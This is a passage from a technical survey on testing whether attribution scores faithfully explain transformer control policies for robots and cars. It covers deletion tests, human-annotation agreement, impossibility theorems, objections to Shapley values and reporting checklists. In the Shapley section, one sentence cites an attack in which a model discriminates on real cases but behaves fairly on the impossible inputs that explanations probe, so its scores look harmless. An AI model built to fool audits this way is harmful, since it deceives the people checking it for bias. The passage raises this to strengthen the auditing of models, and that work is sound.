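In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) applied this kind of test to OpenVLA-OFT, a transformer policy that controls a robot, on 30 simulated tasks. They divided each task into three to six phases and treated each input in each phase as one block. There were four inputs: two camera views, the robot's body state and the instruction. They replaced a block with average values (or an empty instruction), let the robot continue in the changed environment, and recorded whether it still succeeded. The table shows how well four rankings of the blocks did when Kim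 and Park deleted or kept the top one to five. The deletion score here measures lost success, so higher is better in both columns.

| Ranking | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values for success | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Loss of success from one block | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Kim and Park conclude that their Shapley values are more faithful than the immediate change in the action. That is fair for task success, but the test uses the same outcome and the same replacement as the Shapley values, while the action-based ranking measures influence on the next action. That ranking could be perfectly faithful to the next action and still rank blocks badly for success. The random ranking is a valuable control because it shows how much damage replacing a randomly chosen block does.

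Kim and Park also repeated the attribution with grey, blurred and noisy replacements. The rankings correlated with each other at 0.73 to 0.82. This is more consistent than Huber and colleagues' results, but Kim and Park ranked only 12 to 24 large blocks rather than thousands of pixels.

A separate check on a small artificial game, where the true Shapley values could be calculated, gave an average error below 0.03 with 128 random orders. This confirms that the sampling works, but not that Shapley values are the right description of the robot.

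### Repeating across seeds and small noise

Sampling methods such as random masking give slightly different scores on every run, so the simplest repetition is to rerun the method on the same policy with a different random seed. If the highest-scoring token changes, the analyst needs more samples.

A different test is to train the policy again from another seed and compare the scores. Afifi compared four separately trained copies of each routing policy and found that they agreed on the top-scored customer only about half the time. With the transformer encoder, they agreed on the most important group of features at least 95% of the time. The copies also agreed on the best alternative customer only about half the time, so they were somewhat different policies. Faithful scores should differ between such policies, so the disagreement over the top-scored customer does not show that the scores are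 unreliable.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà made a similar comparison with ten copies of the language model BERT. They argue that copies with the same predictions should get similar scores. But two policies can drive identically and still use their inputs differently, as in the example of the two speedometers, so disagreement between seeds doesn't prove that the scores for any one policy are wrong. It does limit what an analyst can say about the training method in general.

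Small input noise is easier to interpret. The noise should be no larger than the sensor's normal error, and the analyst should record F as well as the scores. In the two-state example, raising the current speed by 5% changes the obstacle's gradient only from 3.824 to 3.845. If the token ranking in a real policy changes while F hardly changes, the order of those tokens isn't worth reporting. If F also changes sharply, the policy itself is sensitive near that input.

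### Agreement with human-marked regions

A common shortcut is to compare the scores with what people consider important. Makowski and colleagues did this for four navigation models at 200 decision points. The table gives the percentage of each map's top-scored area that fell inside the regions people had marked.

| Model | Top 1%, masking | Top 1%, IG | Top 10%, masking | Top 10%, IG | Top 50%, masking | Top 50%, IG |
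|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 66 | 52 | 52 | 46 | 36 | 37 |
| AwareVLN | 60 | 46 | 55 | 43 | 40 | 38 |
| DualVLN | 55 | 42 | 49 | 42 | 39 | 40 |
| NaVILA | 48 | 47 | 42 | 44 | 34 | 37 |

"Masking" is the random-masking score from *Embodied Interpretability*, and IG stands for integrated gradients. Masking led for the top 1% of pixels, but in most models it no longer led by the top 50%.

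The table lacks a random map, whose percentage would equal the share of the image that people marked. For DualVLN, the figure for integrated gradients only falls from 42% in the top 1% to 40% in the top half. If people marked about 40% of the image, that map is hardly better than random. The two methods also explained different targets, since masking measured the change in planned movement and integrated gradients used the log-probability of the answer.

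Even a perfect match with human annotations would not establish that an attribution map is faithful. Suppose a car has learned to brake for the painted stripes of a crossing rather than for pedestrians. If people mark the pedestrian, a faithful map scores badly because it highlights the stripes, while a map that highlights human figures scores 100%. Finding policies that rely on the wrong cue is one of the main reasons for using attribution, and faithful maps of those policies should differ from human annotations.

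Makowski and colleagues also conclude from the percentages that the models are about equally sensitive to cues that people consider irrelevant. That conclusion assumes that the maps are faithful, whereas using the same percentages to judge the maps assumes that the models rely on the marked regions. The percentages can't support both conclusions, but blurring the marked and unmarked regions separately would help decide between them.

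Agreement with human judgment has some value when there is independent evidence that a policy uses the right cue. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric* reports that its ranking of methods matched human preferences better than rankings from existing measures did, so maps that convince people can also be faithful.

### A minimal test protocol

For a policy that runs in a simulator, a reasonable minimum is:

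1. Write down the target score, the replacement and the claim before looking at any scores.
2. Choose a few hundred decisions from many different episodes, including moments when the action changes.
3. Randomise the output layer, then each earlier layer, and compare rankings and top tokens.
4. Delete and keep the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens. Use at least two replacements, one of them from real recordings, and include random and most-recent-first orders as controls.
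5. Train a copy of the policy with one planted cue, confirm by switching the cue that the copy uses it, and check where the cue ranks.
6. Change the supposed cause in the simulator, then change something irrelevant by a similar amount.
7. Repeat the scoring with new seeds and small noise, and calculate the uncertainty across episodes rather than frames.

Without a simulator, the analyst can replace step 6 with edits to recorded states, checking that each edited state could really occur.

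| Sign of failure | Likely reason |
|---|---|
| The ranking survives random weights | The scores follow the input or the architecture |
| A random order does as well as the scores | The ranking is uninformative, or the policy reacts to any missing input |
| A method wins only with its own replacement | The test repeats the method |
| Changing something irrelevant moves F as much as changing the supposed cause | The claim is wrong, or the edit itself disturbs the policy |
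| The planted cue works but ranks low | The method misses even a simple cause |
| The top tokens change under noise while F stays the same | The scores are too unstable to rank |

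## What each kind of score lets you claim

A score that passes these tests still supports only some claims about a decision. If the current state scored 4, an engineer needs to know whether that number describes a small change, a comparison with another situation or the effect of a removal. The table sorts the methods into five kinds and gives, for each kind, one claim about the braking decision that the scores support and one that they don't.

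| What the score measures | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Local sensitivity (gradients) | A slightly higher current speed would raise F, by 1.5 per unit | Removing the obstacle would lower F by 3.82 |
| Contribution relative to a baseline (integrated gradients, Shapley values) | Compared with an open road at the same speed, the obstacle adds 3 to F | The policy ignores speed |
| Necessity (removal) | Zeroing the current state lowers F from 5 to 1 | Without the current state, the car would not have braked |
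| Sufficiency (keeping only some tokens) | The current state alone is enough to make the car brake | Only the current state is enough |
| Routing of information (attention) | The current state has three times the weight of the previous one | The current state accounts for three quarters of F |

The removal score of 4 in the necessity row measures how much the preference for braking weakens. The action doesn't change, because the car brakes whenever F is positive and F is still 1. Keeping only the previous state also gives F = 1, so either state is sufficient for braking and neither is necessary.

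### Necessity and sufficiency as frequencies

*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin et al., 2021) defines both terms as probabilities. The sufficiency of a condition is how often the outcome occurs when the condition holds, and its necessity is how often the condition holds when the outcome occurs.

Suppose the car brakes hard when F is above 4. As before, one recorded state in ten contains an obstacle, the speed is always 1, and 80% of states with an obstacle are followed by another state with one. F is then 2 with no obstacle, 5 with an obstacle in one of the two successive states and 6 with an obstacle in both. The car brakes hard every time the current state contains an obstacle, so the sufficiency of that condition is 1. Hard braking occurs in 12% of cases, and the current state contains an obstacle in 10%, so the necessity is 10/12, or 0.83. In the other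 cases of hard braking, the obstacle has just disappeared.

An engineer investigating one decision needs a different calculation. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures necessity by changing only the feature in question, and sufficiency by holding it fixed while the others change. In the two-state example, removing the current obstacle lowers F to 2, so the obstacle was necessary for hard braking on this occasion. It was also sufficient if the speeds stay at 1, but not if both may fall to 0, because F can then drop to 3. An analyst who claims sufficiency therefore has to list what they varied.

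### Nine pairs of scores for one decision

The next table collects the token scores for the two-state example. All rows except attention are in units of F.

| Method | Previous state | Current state |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Gradient times input | 0.5 | 5.32 |
| Attention times its gradient | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Integrated gradients from zeros | 0.74 | 4.26 |
| Integrated gradients from an open road | 0 | 3 |
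| Loss from zeroing the state | 0.5 | 4 |
| Loss from hiding the state | −1 | 3 |
| Shapley value, zero replacement | 0.75 | 4.25 |
| F with only this state kept, zeros elsewhere | 1 | 4.5 |

The methods disagree because they compare different things. Gradient times input gives the current state 0.82 more than attention times its gradient does, because it also counts how much the obstacle increases attention to its own state. Integrated gradients credit both speeds when the baseline is a stationary car, but not when it is a car moving at the same speed on an open road.

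The last row shows why zeroing and Shapley values differ. The two states are worth 1 and 4.5 separately but 5 together, which is 0.5 less than their sum. Shapley values subtract half of this shortfall from each state's score, while zeroing subtracts all of it from each.

An engineer deciding whether to shorten the policy's memory should use the hiding row, because F would rise to 6 without the previous state. The open-road row is the one to use for explaining why the car brakes more now than a moment ago.

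Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Before treating a difference as a real disagreement, they recommend checking that both methods used the same target score, features, baseline and replacement, and that sampling error is small. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement mainly to how methods handle interactions between features and correlated features. The shortfall of 0.5 is an interaction between features.

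Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* that attribution methods give such different results that they can't all capture the same idea of an "important" feature, and that many lack a clear interpretation. This is a good reason to avoid the word "important" in a report. But most rows of the table have an exact meaning once the analyst states the comparison, as in "F falls by 4 when zeros replace the current state".

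### Why complete scores can fail near the input

Engineers often want to know what a small change would do, such as whether a slightly higher speed would make the car brake more. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large class of methods can do no better than guessing at such questions. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The scores are complete, so they add up to the target score minus its average at the baseline.
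- The scores are linear in the following sense. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.
- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the question covers.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

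Integrated gradients and the usual form of SHAP are both complete and linear. Policies that depend only on speed show how they fail. The current speed is 1 and the baseline is 0, so by completeness the score must equal F(1) − F(0). Each policy below changes linearly between the speeds shown.

| Policy | F at 0 | F at 0.75 | F at 1 | F at 1.25 | Score for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
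| B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | −3 |

A positive score doesn't mean that raising the feature raises F. Policies A, B and C all get a score of 2, but at a slightly higher speed A brakes more readily, B brakes less readily and C brakes exactly as before. Policy D behaves exactly like A near the current speed, yet its score is −3.

Any rule for reading the scores has to treat A and B alike. If it answers "braking increases" with probability q, it is right about A with probability q and right about B with probability 1 − q. Bilodeau and colleagues express this through specificity and sensitivity, the probabilities of a correct answer for each of the two behaviours, taking the worst model in each case:

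specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip also achieves a total of 1.

The theorem covers only the worst case, so trained networks may or may not have this problem in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted the result. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images, every method did about as well as guessing. None of the networks was a transformer policy, but the results make it unwise to assume that training removes the problem.

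Baseline scores can still be useful despite the theorem. In the two-state example, the obstacle feature is either 0 or 1, so the theorem's continuity condition fails, and the open-road score of 3 is exactly the amount by which F falls when the obstacle disappears. Conditional Shapley values, which Beechey and colleagues use, also fall outside the theorem when features are correlated, because they can then assign credit to one feature for another's function. They are still complete, so they would give policies A, B and C the same score of 2.

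### Asking the policy directly

For a small enough change, the gradient always distinguishes a model that is sensitive to a feature from one that isn't, as Bilodeau and colleagues also prove. For larger changes, they recommend running the model on changed inputs. Suppose F can't change by more than L per unit of the feature. The question is whether F moves by at least ε when the feature rises by up to δ. Testing n random values in that range never raises a false alarm, and it detects a sensitive model with probability

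1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a detection rate of 92%. If L is 100, reaching 90% takes 575 runs, because the policy could react within a much narrower range of values. Testing combinations of features takes far more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 for ten features that change together, with L = 1. At the 0.079 seconds per run reported for π0.5, these would take about 26 minutes, which is acceptable for investigating an accident but not for monitoring a robot while it works.

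*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the negative results beyond complete and linear methods. The paper defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some behaviour on other inputs that the prediction alone leaves possible. A single gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because the slope could change completely just beyond the input. It becomes informative if the slope is bounded and can't change too quickly. SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth.

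Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because Günther and colleagues show that the negative results hold for any finite number of them. They still consider such explanations useful for exploration and debugging, but for higher-stakes uses they suggest adding information about how complex or stable the model is. For example, an analyst of a driving policy could report how much the gradient of F changes over the relevant range of speeds. The paper's results cover tabular data, so they fit a policy with named state features better than one that reads camera images.

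### Objections to Shapley values

The main argument for Shapley values is that they are the only scores that satisfy a short list of axioms. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) argues that this uniqueness doesn't make them good explanations.

**Both ways of removing a feature can produce misleading scores.** Conditional sampling can credit a feature that the model never uses, while independent sampling creates impossible inputs. Kumar and colleagues cite an attack that exploits those inputs, in which a model discriminates on real cases but behaves fairly on impossible ones, so its scores look harmless. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) defends independent sampling, noting that its scores can be read causally, as the effect of setting the inputs by hand, and that the most common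 software uses it. Under this causal reading, independent sampling still creates impossible inputs.

**Redundant features change the scores.** Suppose F is 6 when there is an obstacle and the car is moving, and 0 otherwise. The obstacle and the speed each score 3. If the state also lists the speed in a second unit, and either figure reveals the speed, the obstacle's score rises to 4 and each speed figure scores 1, even though the policy behaves the same way. Treating the two figures as one feature restores the original scores, but the analyst has to know that they are redundant. Kumar and colleagues also discuss a variant that gives all the credit to the feature that determines the other, but object that its scores then depend on how much the analyst knows about causes.

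**Scores can hide differences between features that a model multiplies together.** If the features are independent and their averages are all zero, they all get the same score. For the values 1, 2 and 10, the output is 20 and each feature scores 6.67. Equal scores are reasonable as a measure of what each feature contributes, because setting any of them to its average makes the product zero. They don't help in deciding which feature to change. The gradients are 20, 10 and 2, so a small increase in the smallest value has the largest effect.

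**SHAP may compare the output with a value that never occurs.** It explains why the output differs from its average. In the hard-braking example, F averages 2.44 over the recorded states, but it is always 2, 5 or 6. Comparing the output with its value in a real situation, such as an open road, avoids this problem.

**There is no standard way to turn the scores into claims.** Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP scores but still used them to decide whether a model was ready for use. Watson and colleagues interpret a feature's Shapley value as the average amount by which knowing the feature makes a set of features more sufficient for the outcome. They think reporting the sufficient sets themselves is clearer. For the braking decision, "either state alone makes the car brake" is easier to use than the scores 0.75 and 4.25.

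A later paper, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), shows that even exact Shapley values can assign zero to a relevant feature and a nonzero value to an irrelevant one. If a feature lowers F by 3 on its own but raises it by 3 once another feature is known, its two effects average to zero. Reporting both effects would show that the two features interact.

These objections rule out using Shapley values as a general ranking of importance. They are weaker against a narrow use, such as taking the difference between this decision and a stated, realistic alternative and dividing it among a few groups of features.

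### From one action to a strategy or a goal

Scores for one action describe the policy around one input or between that input and a baseline. A strategy covers what the policy does in many situations. Suppose a second braking policy matches the two-state policy up to a speed of 1.5 but never brakes above that speed. The table of nine methods would be the same for both policies, because none of its numbers involves a speed above 1. At a speed of 2, the second policy would drive into an obstacle that the first would brake for.

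Researchers have often claimed more than such scores support. Of the 46 published claims about game-playing agents that Atrey and colleagues collected, 40 used a saliency map to explain the agent's behaviour. One claim was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. A saliency map can show that the diver's pixels affect the action, but not that the agent mistook the diver for an enemy.

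Summaries of an agent's behaviour in selected situations give a broader view. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports that an earlier study combined such summaries with saliency maps, but that users found the maps hard to interpret correctly. The paper replaces the maps with reward decomposition, which shows the types of reward the agent expects from each action.

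Goals are even harder to identify, because different goals can lead to the same action. A car that brakes for a cardboard box may be avoiding all collisions or copying recorded drivers who brake for boxes. The box would get a high score either way. To tell these goals apart, an engineer needs a situation where they would lead to different actions, such as when the car approaches an object that the recorded drivers usually drive over.

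Even extensive observation may not settle the question. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives theoretical limits on how well behaviour alone can predict what an agent will do in a new environment, assuming the agent uses a model of the world. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore combines behavioural tests with information about the environment and the agent's plans extracted from inside the model.

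Scores also describe only the policy. If blood pressure gets a high score for a treatment policy, the measurement affects the dose the policy recommends. The score doesn't show whether that dose would help the patient.

### What a report should state

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for attribution studies, with ten items covering the model and its output, the method and the evidence. For a single decision, the answers can fit in a short table like this one, which reports the braking decision.

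| Item | Braking decision |
|---|---|
| Target score | Braking logit minus continuing logit, F = 5 |
| Unit | One signed score per state token |
| Baseline | Open road in both states at the same speed, F = 2 |
| Method | Integrated gradients along a straight line |
| Result | Previous state 0, current state 3 |
| Tests passed | The scores add up to 5 − 2; removing the obstacle lowers F by 3; replacing the value formula with −x + 3y changes the current state's score to −0.75 |
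| Supported claim | The obstacle raises the preference for braking by 3 compared with an open road |
| Limits | The baseline hides the effect of speed, and the car would also brake on the open road |

For a Decision Transformer, the report should also include the target return, since the action depends on it. For removal methods, it should include the replacement instead of the baseline. For sampling methods, it should also include the number of samples, the random seeds and the spread of the scores. If a heatmap clips, smooths or rescales the scores, the caption should describe how, because these changes can make two maps of the same scores look quite different.

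The report should also include failed tests. Sarpong and Commey advise against basing strong claims about a model's reasoning on a method that barely responds to changes in the model's parameters. An engineer whose method fails this way can still use the map to choose what to test, then change the obstacle or the speed directly and report the effect on F.
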